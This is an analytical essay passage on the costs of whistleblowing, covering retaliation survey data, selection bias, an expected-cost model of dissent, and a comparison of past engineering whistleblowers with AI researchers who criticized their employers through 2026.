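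Drug-industry whistleblowers reported similar problems. In 2010, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues studied 26 of them, all of whom had sued under the False Claims Act, the law that Boisjoly tried to use against Thiokol. They stood to receive 15–25% of whatever the government recovered, but Beri and Baker report that half had stress-related health problems such as panic attacks, insomnia and anxiety.

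All these figures depend on people's own accounts of their health and its causes. Nobody examined the whistleblowers before they spoke up, and neither study compared them with similar people who had lost their jobs for other reasons. Long unemployment and lawsuits make many people ill. The results therefore show poor health is common among whistleblowers who end up in serious disputes, but not how much of it comes from whistleblowing itself. Kenny and colleagues found that meaningful work after the disclosure eased the damage, which fits McDonald's remark that redesigning the shuttle's joints was the best therapy he could have had.

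Scientists who report a colleague for faking results are usually accusing a person rather than contradicting an employer. In 1995 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences told young researchers that they had "an unmistakable obligation to act" if they suspected misconduct. In *Veteran Whistleblowers Advise Other Would-Be 'Ethical Resisters' To Carefully Weigh Personal Consequences*, Hoke reported that many researchers who had tried to do so had lost their careers, and that some scholars of whistleblowing thought the committee's advice was irresponsible. One of the researchers, Carolyn Phinney, had won $1.246 million in court, but she had developed post-traumatic stress disorder and was unemployed. These accounts do not show what proportion of scientists who report a colleague do so without trouble.

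### Surveys of ordinary employees

Janet Near and Marcia Miceli, who wrote the 1985 definition of whistleblowing, doubted that the gloomy picture was accurate. In *Whistle-Blowing* (1996), they reviewed the evidence on whether most whistleblowers suffer retaliation and complained that scholars from different fields had not combined their findings, which let myths about whistleblowers survive.

A survey of employees in general can identify people who reported misconduct and ask what happened to them, without starting from known whistleblowers. The Ethics Resource Center, an American nonprofit, has surveyed employees since 1994. It began asking whether they had seen and reported misconduct in 2000, and has tracked retaliation since 2007. Its 2011 survey covered nearly 4,700 employees, according to O'Neill and Jones, in *Increasing Levels of Workplace Retaliation Reported in National Survey*.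 CFA Institute's *Retaliation against Whistle-Blowers* (2012) reports that 45% of those surveyed had seen wrongdoing, 65% of those had reported it, and 22% of those who reported it said they had experienced retaliation. That is about 1,400 people who had reported something, of whom about 300 felt punished for it.

The 22% counts what employees believed had happened to them. IR Magazine's *Retaliation against employees who report corporate misconduct on the rise* (2012) points out that some of these beliefs could be mistaken, such as when someone blames their report for missing a promotion they would not have received anyway. Employees may also be unaware of real retaliation, for example if they never learn that a manager vetoed their raise because of a complaint.

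Retaliation rates also vary widely between workplaces. In the 2009 survey, 15% of those who made reports experienced retaliation, but the rate was 59% among employees who felt "extreme pressure" to compromise their standards, according to the Whistleblowers Blog. The 2011 survey found a rate of 2% in companies with comprehensive ethics programs, as CFA Institute reports. The programs may not be the only cause, since companies that treat their employees well are probably also more likely to set them up. Still, an engineer estimating her own risk would learn more from how her company has treated earlier complaints than from a national average.

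It would be convenient if later surveys had confirmed the 22%, but they have not. The Ethics Resource Center now operates as part of a larger body, and the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) gives the American rates for employees of for-profit companies in six different years:

| Year | Reporters who said they experienced retaliation |
|---|---|
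| 2007 | 13% |
| 2009 | 15% |
| 2011 | 21% |
| 2013 | 22% |
| 2017 | 44% |
| 2020 | 79% |

(The 2011 figure is one point lower than the one in the original coverage, probably because it leaves out government and nonprofit employees.)

American employers probably did not become almost four times as likely to retaliate in seven years. Part of the increase from 2017 to 2020 may come from a change in the survey question. Through 2017, people could answer only "yes" or "no". In 2020 they could say that they had experienced retaliation after every report, after some reports or never, and the first two answers both counted as "yes". Someone who had made five reports and faced retaliation after one might have answered "no" to the old question. The pandemic was also disrupting workplaces in 2020. The retaliation rate that year was 86% in organizations that had gone through a major change, such as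 a merger or new top management, and 54% in those that had not. Neither the new answers nor the pandemic explains the doubling between 2013 and 2017, which came before both.

Most of the increase came from managers. In 2020, 92% of top managers who had reported misconduct said they had experienced retaliation, up 62 points from 2013. The rate for non-managers, which is more relevant to a staff engineer, was 45%, up 24 points.

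The forms of retaliation in the 2020 survey were often mild. The most common were that coworkers (24%) or a supervisor (23%) had ignored the person or begun treating them differently. But 19% said that someone had damaged their property, the same share as had received a poor performance review. That is a strange result, and it suggests that some people answered carelessly. (A similar figure from 2011 has caused confusion. CFA Institute writes that 31% of whistleblowers had their property attacked, but only 22% experienced retaliation of any kind, so it must mean 31% of that smaller group, or about 7% of everyone who reported misconduct.)

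The measured retaliation rate also depends on how researchers ask about misconduct. For 2020, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative first reported a median rate of 61% across ten countries, based on a general question about whether people had seen and reported anything wrong. The next edition of its survey, *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2023), instead combined answers about 26 specific kinds of misconduct and reported a median of 46% across 42 countries. The organization described that rate as unchanged since the previous survey, so the rate for 2020 could be 61% or 46%, depending on the question used.

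In a survey for the consulting firm EY's *Global Integrity Report*, a much lower share of employees, 16%, said they had faced retaliation or seen someone else face it when someone reported an issue. Four in ten board members said the same. The share who experienced retaliation themselves must be lower still, although EY may also have asked people who had never reported anything.

Workforce surveys therefore do not reliably find less retaliation than studies of known whistleblowers. The American rate for 2020 was higher than the rate among Beri and Baker's famous cases. This is probably because surveys count a colleague's coldness as retaliation, while newspapers would rarely report it. The difference probably doesn't mean that an office worker who complains about a hiring decision runs a greater risk than someone who exposes a company in the national press.

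### How selection can turn 22% into 74%

Even if the 22% figure from 2011 was correct, studies of known whistleblowers could have found much higher rates because of selection bias, which occurs when the people studied differ systematically from the group the researchers want to describe.

If 1,000 employees report misconduct and their employers punish 220 of them, the true rate of retaliation is 22%. But a researcher looking for people to interview might find one in ten of those who were punished and only one in a hundred of the others. The sample would then contain 22 people who suffered retaliation and about eight who did not. The researcher would calculate a retaliation rate of about 74%, more than three times the true rate, even if everyone in the sample told the truth.

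If *r* is the true rate of retaliation and punished people are *k* times as likely as others to enter the sample, the share of the sample that suffered retaliation is *kr* / (*kr* + 1 − *r*). With *r* at 0.22 and *k* at 10, this is 2.2 / 2.98, or 74%. The next table gives the results for other values.

| True rate of retaliation | Punished people twice as likely to enter the sample | Five times as likely | Ten times as likely |
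|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 36% | 53% |
| 22% | 36% | 59% | 74% |
| 46% | 63% | 81% | 89% |

A larger sample would not help, because finding 3,000 whistleblowers in the same way would still give 74%, with a smaller margin of error.

Ten is only an example, since nobody has measured how much likelier punished people are to enter a study, but there are good reasons to think the number is well above one. An employee whose complaint led to a quick repair has no reason to hire a lawyer, call a journalist or join a support group. People who contact support groups have usually suffered reprisals already, and often several agencies have failed to help them. Alford's *Whistleblowers* drew on interviews and on such support groups. His method was a good way to learn what retaliation does to people, but it would be a poor way to learn how many people experience it.

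Selection can also make outcomes look better than they are. Employers often settle disputes on condition that the employee keeps quiet, and people who have signed such agreements can't easily talk to researchers. Others may be too ill or too tired of the subject to take part. People in both groups have often suffered a great deal, but they seem unlikely to outnumber the dissenters who never had any trouble and whom nobody has heard of.

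The formula can also work backwards. In Beri and Baker's sample, 57% to 67% suffered retaliation. If the true rate among comparable people was 22%, punished whistleblowers must have been about five to seven times as likely as others to get onto the lists. That is quite plausible, since a dismissal makes a better news story. If the true rate was 46%, they only had to be about twice as likely. We can't determine from the sample which rate is right.

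### Minor complaints and public dissent

Even given the selection bias, 22% may not be the right figure for public dissenters either, because most people in the workforce surveys had done something much less provocative than testify against their employer.

The Ethics Resource Center counted a report if the employee had told "an appropriate person who could help address the situation", according to its *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), so telling a supervisor would be enough. Most of the people it called whistleblowers had gone to their employers first, according to its *Just What is a Whistleblower?* The misconduct was often fairly ordinary. In 2020, American employees saw favoritism most often, ahead of managers lying to employees and conflicts of interest. A worker who complained that her supervisor gave his friends the best shifts would count the same as Boisjoly.

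If very few of the people who report problems do so publicly, the average punishment rate is almost no guide to how often public dissenters are punished. Suppose that two in every 100 go public and that employers punish 70% of those who do. The average would be 22% if employers punished 21% of the other 98. It would also be 22% if employers punished none of the public dissenters and just over 22% of the others.

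The surveys also miss some of the people who suffered most. In 2023 the Ethics & Compliance Initiative surveyed only people who worked at least 20 hours a week for a single employer, which excluded anyone who had been fired and was still looking for work. If 100 employees reported misconduct, 30 of them suffered retaliation, and ten of those 30 were out of work at the time of the survey, it would reach only 90 of the 100, including 20 who had suffered retaliation. It would find a retaliation rate of 22% when the true rate was 30%.

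Timing causes a similar problem. The surveys ask mainly about misconduct from the past 12 months. According to the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, retaliation usually starts within three weeks of a report but can continue for a year or longer. Someone who reported a problem last month may truthfully say that nothing has happened, then get a bad review months later. McDonald's career stalled years after he testified, so a survey in the late 1980s might have recorded him as someone his company had promoted.

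A critic quoted by Compliance Week also objected that the 2011 survey concentrated on people who had reported internally, and so missed those whom harassment had silenced before they could report anything. An employer that frightens people out of complaining would receive few reports and might therefore have little retaliation to count, so a low rate could be a sign of either a very good workplace or a very bad one.

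Public dissenters are probably punished at a higher rate, because they embarrass the people who have power over their careers, everyone knows who they are, and the subject usually matters to the company. The 59% rate among employees under extreme pressure in 2009 supports this, since their managers may have wanted the rules broken. Beri and Baker's sample is also closer to public dissent than the surveys are. Half of their whistleblowers went outside the organization from the start, and at least 83% had done so by the end. Some of the difference between their 57–67% and the survey's 22% may therefore reflect a real difference in risk.

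But publicity can sometimes protect people. Beri and Baker note that outsiders can see when an employer retaliates against a publicly named whistleblower, which may discourage retaliation. The FAA gave Pope real work only after his story was on a front page, and Thiokol gave McDonald his duties back only after Congress took an interest. Both had already suffered by then, so their cases are evidence only that publicity can limit the damage.

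These studies suggest that an employee who reports a problem inside a company has perhaps a 20 to 50 percent chance of some form of retaliation, and a much smaller chance of losing the job. The risk is probably higher for scientists and engineers who contradict their employers in public, but none of these studies gives a reliable figure for it.

A better study would select its subjects before anyone knew what would happen to them. Researchers could take everyone who signed an open letter or testified at a hearing on a certain date, find comparable colleagues who had not, and follow both groups for ten years. The 13 signers of the "Right to Warn" letter are too few, and six of them were anonymous. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the petition about the pace of AI development would be enough, but a study of them would probably understate what happens to someone who accuses an employer on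 their own.

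## How the expected cost of dissent deters others

An engineer considering contradicting her employer can't know whether she will fare like McDonald or like Boisjoly. She has to weigh each possible harm by its likelihood and compare the total with what she hopes to achieve.

The expected cost of dissent is the chance of each possible harm times its size, added up over all the harms. On the other side are the chance that speaking will change the outcome, times the value of that change to her, and the worth to her of acting on her conscience. If *p* is the chance of changing the outcome, *V* the value of the change, *C* the worth of a clear conscience, and *q* and *L* the chance and size of each harm, she speaks if

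*pV* + *C* > *q*₁*L*₁ + *q*₂*L*₂ + *q*₃*L*₃ + …

Few people do this calculation explicitly, and a lost friendship has no obvious monetary value. But anyone who decides to speak or stay silent has somehow compared the two sides, and the formula helps to show what would change their decision.

### A small chance of ruin

Suppose that an engineer believes her company's product is unsafe. All the numbers here are invented.

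| Possible harm | Chance | Size | Chance times size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad review and no bonus | 50% | $10,000 | $5,000 |
| Dismissal, then a similar job elsewhere | 10% | $150,000 | $15,000 |
| Ruin: a lawsuit and exclusion from her field | 2% | $2,000,000 | $40,000 |
| Expected cost | | | $60,000 |

She thinks there is a 5% chance that speaking will get the product fixed, and she would give up $400,000 to see that happen, so that chance is worth $20,000 to her. Acting on her conscience is worth another $30,000. The total of $50,000 is less than the $60,000 she expects speaking to cost her, so she stays silent.

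A bad review is 25 times as likely as ruin, but ruin makes up two-thirds of the expected cost. If her employer promised never to give critics a bad review, the expected cost would fall only to $55,000, and she would still stay silent. Halving the chance of ruin would lower it to $40,000, and she would speak. So a company that usually tolerates dissent can still silence people if it occasionally ruins someone for it.

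The table probably understates the deterrent effect of possible ruin. Most people would rather lose $40,000 for certain than take a 2% chance of losing everything they own, which is why they buy insurance. Sussek, writing on corporate misconduct, notes that employees may keep quiet if the expected cost is more than they are "willing or able to bear". Someone with a sick child and no savings may be unable to bear a loss that a wealthier colleague could.

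The engineer also has no good way to tell whether her chance of ruin is 1% or 4%, though the expected cost would be $40,000 at 1% and $100,000 at 4%. She will probably guess from the cases she has heard of, which are mostly like Wigand's. Employees whose real risk is modest can therefore be frightened into silence by the same selection bias that misleads researchers.

Her chance of making a difference also depends on her colleagues. If five other engineers know about the same fault, one of them may report it, so her report adds less. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner suggests it may explain why larger organizations have more wrongdoing, since everyone can assume someone else will report it.

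### When dismissal costs more or less

The formula predicts that more people will speak out if losing a job does them less harm, even if nothing else changes. Unemployment insurance is a good test of this because the government can change benefits without changing how employers treat critics or regulators handle complaints.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that after large increases in American unemployment benefits, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also increased, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were about real problems. The effects were concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, judging by poor employee relations and weak internal controls and monitoring. This is what one would expect if fear of dismissal had been keeping people quiet, since higher benefits matter little to employees who aren't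 worried about losing their jobs.

To keep its unemployment fund solvent, North Carolina cut the maximum weekly benefit in 2013 from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20. This halved the most a person could receive, from about $14,000 to $7,000. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2022) used the cut to study complaints of sexual harassment. Reporting harassment is not the same as public dissent, but the person reporting it also risks her job.

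Nobody can count the complaints that people didn't file, so Dahl and Knepper looked at the merit of the ones they did. If victims become more afraid of dismissal, those with weaker or less serious cases should be the first to stop filing complaints, and a larger share of the remaining complaints should have merit. The share that the federal agency judged to have merit rose by 7 percentage points after the cut, an increase of more than 30% relative to comparison states.

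The agency counts a settlement as a sign of merit, and workers who can't afford to be unemployed may settle more readily, so the cut could have raised the figure without deterring anyone from complaining. But the results were similar when Dahl and Knepper separated settlements from the agency's own findings. The method is also valid only if the cut did not make harassers behave worse. If harassment became more severe because victims had fewer options, complaints would have more merit for that reason.

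Confidentiality agreements also seem to keep people quiet. Dahl and Knepper describe research by Sockin and colleagues on laws that limited such agreements. Where these laws loosened the restrictions on workers, employees gave their companies lower ratings online, and more of their reviews mentioned bullying or harassment. Many of these employees had presumably held the same opinions before the laws changed.

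### Protection works if breaking it is expensive

Legal protection should reduce what people expect to lose by speaking, either by making dismissal less likely or by compensating those who are dismissed. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) tested this in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, using the public-policy exception to at-will employment, which state courts adopted at different times. Fifteen states had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. The researchers compared injury rates before and after adoption with rates in states that had not yet adopted it.

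Injury and illness rates fell by 11–13% after a state adopted the exception. The effect appeared within a year and lasted for several years. Johnson and colleagues estimate that the exception explains about 14% of the national decline in fatal injury rates between 1980 and 1994. The effect was much larger at unionized employers, where workers had more help in making claims.

The study measured injuries rather than complaints, so it is only indirect evidence that more people spoke up. The exception also protected workers who claimed compensation for an injury, and employers may have improved safety mainly to avoid paying those claims. But compliance with safety regulations also improved, which is consistent with employers responding to a greater risk of complaints.

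Statutory protections had much weaker effects on average, and reduced injuries substantially only where employers faced large penalties for violating them. Under the public-policy exception, a dismissed worker could win punitive damages, which can be very large. But an employer that retaliates against someone for complaining to OSHA under the general workplace-safety law pays no fine. An employee who knows this has little reason to think the law will deter her manager.

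### Paying people to speak

Rewards add another benefit to the left side of the formula. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first revealed the fraud. Employees revealed 17% of the 152 frauds exposed by someone other than the company's management or board, more than auditors or the securities regulator did.

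Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% in other industries. The government pays for much of American healthcare, so employees there can often sue for a reward under the False Claims Act. Three whistleblowers in the sample whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million.

Healthcare differs from other industries in many ways, and the sample included only 27 employee whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues tested some other explanations and found that employees in regulated industries were not generally more likely to reveal fraud, and that the difference remained after accounting for how many layers of management companies in each industry had. Frivolous lawsuits were less common in healthcare, so the rewards do not seem to have produced many false accusations. *Whistleblower Reward Programs Work, Harvard Business School Study Says* reports a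 similar finding from later research, but it comes from Constantine Cannon, a law firm with an interest in attracting whistleblowers.

Rewards this large could outweigh even a considerable chance of ruin. But most people who might dissent over safety cannot claim them, because a dangerous product does not necessarily involve a false bill to the government.

In the same study, Dyck and colleagues were more pessimistic about legal protection. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees more protection, their share of revealed frauds fell from 18% to 13%, and the researchers concluded that the law had not encouraged them to come forward. But part of that drop reflects a rise in auditors' share, from 6% to 24%. Excluding auditors' cases, employees revealed about 19% of frauds before the law and 17% after it. The figures therefore give no sign that protection helped, but they also don't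 show that employees came forward less often.

Laboratory experiments can change the protection or the reward while keeping everything else the same, but they put a small payment at stake instead of a career. In *Motivating Whistleblowers* (2020), Butler, Serra and Spagnolo had participants decide whether to report a fraud that benefited their group at the public's expense. Financial rewards made them more likely to report it and did not substantially weaken their other motives. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider tested protection from dismissal in *Whistleblower Protection* (2020). When protection was easy to get, participants made more truthful reports but also more false ones, and the false reports gave prosecutors less reason to investigate. Stricter conditions for protection reduced this problem. Protection that is too easy to get can thus make speaking up less risky while also making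 an honest report less likely to achieve anything.

Dyck and colleagues warn that people who speak up are presumably those who expected the benefits to outweigh the costs. Someone who expected to lose everything probably stayed silent, so the losses of known whistleblowers may understate what an average employee would have lost by speaking up. Punished whistleblowers are also easier to find, which biases the evidence in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

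### Fear or futility

Witnesses may also stay silent because they think nothing would change. In a survey of Canadian federal employees, 54% of those who had not acted on inappropriate behavior thought reporting it would make no difference, and 45% feared reprisal, according to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner.

Other surveys differ on which reason for silence is more common. *New Study Shines Light on Chilling Effect of Whistleblower Retaliation* (Schweller, 2024) reports that more than 80% of financial professionals who had witnessed or suspected financial crime had kept quiet, and that nearly half of those who kept quiet mentioned fear of retaliation. NAVEX's *How to build an anti-retaliation culture* describes a 2024 survey by the Institute of Business Ethics in which one in three employees who knew about misconduct did not report it because they expected no corrective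 action. *The Effects of Regulators' Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) cites the same survey as evidence that fear of retaliation is typically the main reason for silence.

These surveys may separate two reasons for staying silent that work together. The engineer in the example would speak if her chance of success doubled to 10%, or if her chance of ruin halved. She could truthfully answer in one survey that speaking was pointless and in another that it was too dangerous. People may also prefer to say that speaking was pointless because that answer sounds less cowardly.

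Research on unemployment benefits shows that people complained more when benefits were larger. Larger benefits do not make a regulator more likely to take a complaint seriously, so futility cannot be the whole reason people stay silent.

Heese and Leonelli came close to testing the other reason. OSHA usually issues a press release when it fines a workplace more than about $40,000 for safety violations, but not when the fine is smaller. They compared counties where OSHA had issued one of 554 press releases from 2003 to 2023 with counties where inspections in the same state and industry, at about the same time, ended in fines below the threshold. Both groups had an inspection and a fine, so the main difference was the publicity.

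In the six months after a press release, employee complaints about other workplaces in the same industry and county rose by about 15%, or roughly 400 extra complaints across all the releases. The increase was larger when the release described a case that had started with an employee's complaint, which suggests that people respond to evidence that complaining works. But the increase also came mostly after releases that mentioned OSHA's program for taking complaints, so some employees may just have learned that the program existed.

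The press releases had most of their effect in states with high union membership, where workers have more protection from retaliation. Unionized states differ from others in many ways, but the result makes sense if people stay silent both because they fear retaliation and because they doubt that complaints work. News that complaints work would then persuade people who were already close to speaking, but few of those who still expect to be fired.

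Both beliefs have some basis. Only 29% of complaints to federal OSHA over the period led to an inspection. In an earlier survey of almost 4,000 employees, which Heese and Leonelli cite, 59% thought they would be identified even if they reported anonymously, and 28% had seen this happen or experienced it themselves.

Some workers stay silent for reasons other than fear of the consequences. ECI's *Increasing Employee Reporting Free From Retaliation* (2015) found that 84% of workers reported misconduct in companies with the most effective ethics programs, compared with 33% in those with the weakest programs or none. In the first group, workers who didn't report misconduct usually said that they or a colleague had already dealt with it.

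### Seeing a colleague punished

A single dismissal could plausibly deter everyone else from dissenting, because it leads them to think dismissal is more likely than they had assumed. The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 said this had happened to their former colleagues. Such claims are common, but little direct evidence supports them.

An accounting professor quoted by SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, thought that public attacks on a whistleblower who had accused President Trump could discourage reporting inside companies, but offered no count of reports before and after the attacks to support this prediction. In 2010 the Ethics Resource Center concluded from a survey that the perception of retaliation was enough to deter employees from reporting, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Study shows benefits of anti-retaliation policies* (2010).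 But employees who think their company retaliates may also think it ignores complaints, and a survey taken at one time can't easily show which belief kept them from reporting.

There is better evidence that people respond to threats they have not personally suffered. Dahl and Knepper cite a study by Grittner and Johnson of a federal program that stepped up immigration enforcement. Hispanic workers became less willing to complain about working conditions, and their injury rates then rose. Most of these workers had presumably not been targets of enforcement, so this is a chilling effect, although they feared the government rather than a vindictive manager.

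Between 2000 and 2015, the share of sexual harassment cases that also involved retaliation rose from 52% to 72%, while the number of harassment charges fell by 37%. Fear of retaliation may have kept more victims from complaining, but there may also have been less harassment to report.

Heese and Leonelli found that news of a successful complaint encourages strangers at other companies to complain. They did not test whether news of a punished complaint discourages them, though one might expect it to. The encouragement faded after about six months, and it is unclear whether fear would fade as quickly. A good test would compare the number of complaints in departments where a critic had just lost her job with the number in similar departments where nobody had. It would have to leave out the critic's own reports, because otherwise complaints would fall merely because she had gone.

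Chilling effects, if they exist, are probably self-reinforcing. According to the preface to *Whistleblowing, Communication and Consequences* (Svenkerud, Sørnes and Browning), a book about misconduct at Norway's national lottery, the risk to a whistleblower grows because others may be unwilling to take it too. Each person who stays silent leaves the next person who speaks up at greater risk. Good examples also seem to encourage others, since people who think their coworkers are ethical are much more willing to speak up, according to the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner.

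### What silence reveals

Companies sometimes point out that only a handful of employees have complained. This is weak evidence that the others are content.

If 40% of a company's 1,000 employees are worried about safety and one in twenty of the worried employees says so, then 20 people speak and 980 stay silent. Of the silent employees, 380 are worried, so knowing that an employee has stayed silent lowers the estimated chance that she is worried only from 40% to about 39%.

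If *w* is the share of people who are worried and *s* is the share of worried people who speak, the chance that a silent person is worried is *w*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ws*). When *w* is 40%, we can infer little from a person's silence about whether they are worried, unless speaking is common among worried people.

| Share of worried employees who speak | Chance that a silent employee is worried |
|---|---|
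| 5% | 39% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 6% |

Harassment is an extreme case of underreporting. Dahl and Knepper report that at least one in 28 American workers experiences it in a year, but only one in 11,000 files a formal charge. Knowing that a worker has not filed a charge lowers the chance that she was harassed only from 3.57% to 3.56%.

A whole group's silence can reveal more than one person's. If four members of a ten-person team are worried and each has an independent 5% chance of speaking, there is an 81% chance that nobody will speak. If 400 people in a company of 1,000 are worried and each has the same 5% chance, the chance that all of them stay silent is practically zero, so total silence would suggest that far fewer than 400 were worried. But that assumes they decide independently. If the company has just dismissed a critic or made everyone sign a non-disparagement agreement,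 the same fear may silence all of them.

In his 1995 book *Private Truths, Public Lies*, the economist Timur Kuran used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of perceived social pressure. An engineer who doubts a launch date but praises it in a meeting is doing this. If she says nothing instead, her colleagues may still take her silence for agreement. Colleagues who have doubts too then underestimate how many people share them, which makes speaking up seem lonelier and more dangerous than it is.

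Kuran also used the theory to explain why opinion can seem to change overnight, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989. People differ in how many others must speak before they will. In a group of ten worried engineers, the first might speak whatever happens, the second if one person already has, the third if two have, and so on. All ten then end up speaking. But if the second engineer is slightly more cautious and waits for two people, only the first speaks. The other nine are just as worried as before, but an outsider would see only one dissenter and take that person for a crank.

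Anyone can claim that a silent majority secretly agrees with them, so the theory needs evidence other than silence, such as an anonymous survey. Dahl and Knepper used anonymous internet searches in a similar way. Searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" rose by about 1.2% for every 1% rise in the unemployment rate, while formal charges hardly changed. Some people may search because of a news story, but the pattern is consistent with more workers having a problem they did not dare to report when jobs were scarce.

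Those who do speak are also unrepresentative. Research reviewed by the Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner found that they tend to be more experienced, better at their jobs, more outgoing, more dominant and less agreeable than others. The formula suggests that people with savings, another job offer or unusually strong convictions are also more likely to speak, since they have less to lose or more to gain. So are those with the most serious concerns, because they are more likely to think the risk is worth taking. The average worried employee may therefore be less alarmed than the ones who go public.

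If agreeable people are more likely than others with the same concerns to stay quiet, an employer may be right that its public critics are unusually stubborn or hard to work with, as several people said of Wigand. But the critics' personalities would then be poor evidence about whether their concerns are justified or how many colleagues share them.

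## How the costs for AI researchers compare

An AI researcher who contradicts her employer risks the same kinds of harm as the engineers at BART and Thiokol, but in different proportions. Several AI dissenters found good work within a year, and no AI company is known to have attacked a critic the way Brown & Williamson attacked Wigand. But AI researchers often have much more money at stake, and American law gives them little protection when they speak to anyone except a boss or a government agency.

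The table compares the main dissenters since 1972. An empty cell means little or nothing is publicly known. The table omits the number of possible employers because it depends more on the field than on the person.

| Dissenter | At stake | Next work | Lawsuits | Attacks on character | Family and health | Public reception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART engineers, 1972 | Salaries | One to two years to recover their careers | Sued BART; settled, reportedly for $75,000 | "Troublemaker", by Blankenzee's account | Financial hardship | Professional award after six years |
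| Boisjoly, 1986 | Salary and profession | Lecturing and forensic engineering | Sued Thiokol and lost | Colleagues shunned him | Depression and post-traumatic stress | Scientific freedom award in 1988 |
| McDonald, 1986 | Post and staff | Stayed at Thiokol until 2001 | | Colleagues resented him | | Congress defended him |
| Wigand, 1993–1997 | $300,000 salary, severance, health cover | Teaching for about $30,000 after 22 months | Company sued him twice | 500-page dossier | Divorce, heavy drinking, reported threats | Hollywood film |
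| Gebru, 2020 | Job and team | Own institute after a year | | Two months of online harassment | | Right Livelihood Award in 2026 |
| Mitchell, 2021 | Job and team | Hugging Face, the same year | | Google said she took confidential files | | |
| Leike, 2024 | Job | Anthropic, the same month | | | | |
| Kokotajlo, 2024 | About $2 million in equity, probably kept | Leads a nonprofit | | | | Testified to the Senate |
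| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Job | Hedge fund | | Company called his memo "racist", by his account | | Viral essay |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni, 2026 | Jobs | | | OpenAI said they mishandled sensitive information | | House Democrats questioned the dismissals |
| Coxon, 2026 | Equity that had not vested | | | | | Posts with about 100 million views |

The AI cases are few and recent, and they are known because they made news. Gebru left Google six years ago, Kokotajlo left OpenAI less than three years ago, and Coxon resigned three months ago, but the older careers can be followed for decades. McDonald's, for example, did not stall until the 1990s.

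The family and health column is empty for every AI case, probably more because such problems went unreported than because there were none. Wigand's drinking and divorce became public because investigators compiled a dossier on him and a magazine writer then spent a long time with him. Nobody has reported in similar detail on the family life of an AI researcher who was dismissed in October.

### Money and new work

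The older dissenters mostly risked their future pay. Wigand's salary eventually fell by 90%, but Brown & Williamson couldn't take back what it had already paid him. AI researchers can also lose past earnings, as Kokotajlo expected to, because so much of their pay is equity.

Coxon resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, according to *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* (Kanchwala, 2026), which cites an interview he gave to Axios. He could have kept quiet until November, collected some equity and then published the same warning, so he gave up that equity to speak two months earlier.

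A researcher who finds a new job quickly can still lose a lot of money. Business Insider's figures for an OpenAI employee in 2024 were a salary of $300,000 and about $500,000 a year in equity. Someone on that package who spends six months out of work and then joins a rival on the same terms loses about $400,000. If she instead goes straight to a nonprofit that pays $200,000, she loses about $600,000 every year. An engineer earning $150,000 who spends 18 months out of work, roughly as long as the BART engineers needed to recover, loses $225,000.

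A dissenter who wants to keep her income therefore has a strong reason to join another AI company, as Leike did. But she may also want to criticize that company, and her new equity in it gives her a reason not to.

AI researchers who want to work on the most capable models have few possible employers. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety with President Trump that month. Leaving out Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, that is a fair list of the American companies where someone could do this work. Few companies made cigarettes or large rocket boosters either. But hardly anyone outside rocketry needed an expert on booster seals, while most technology companies want people who can train models, so an AI researcher's skills are more useful outside the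 field.

### Why AI dissenters may pay less

AI companies compete for experienced researchers, so those who anger one company are still valuable to the others. Leike and Samy Bengio both found new employers quickly, but the critics at BART and Thiokol had no rival company ready to hire them.

AI dissenters also have more sympathy inside the industry. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's warning by saying that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). By contrast, Boisjoly's colleagues at Thiokol shunned him even though an official inquiry had supported him. A prospective employer who shares a dissenter's fears is less likely to consider her disloyal.

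Four days after Coxon's posts, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay asking the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman agreed the same day. This does not prove that Coxon changed anyone's mind, since both companies had also just been through a summer of security failures. But it quickly made his position respectable, whereas the BART engineers waited ten months for a state panel to agree with them.

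The reception was not uniformly friendly. Trump had called AI safety warnings a "hoax" earlier that month, Lau and colleagues report.

AI dissenters can also find work and support outside the companies. Foundations paid for Gebru's institute, and Kokotajlo leads a nonprofit. On 16 September 2026, a coalition including the Future of Life Institute, FAR.AI and Encode AI wrote to the Senate's leaders that AI incidents and "multiple whistleblower accounts" required a strong response (ARI, 2026). Groups like these can employ dissenters, fund them or publicize what they say, and Boisjoly had nothing comparable in Utah.

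There may soon be more such jobs. In September, California passed SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The White House accord also commits the companies to using external auditors. Auditors will need people who know how AI companies work, and former employees are the obvious candidates.

Most of this evidence concerns prominent people such as Leike and Gebru. There is much less evidence about little-known engineers early in their careers.

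### Why they may pay as much or more

Equity is one reason to think public dissent may cost AI researchers more than other scientists and engineers. A researcher who has worked at OpenAI for several years may have most of her savings in the company, and as long as she holds vested equity, she has to trust the company's promise not to cancel it.

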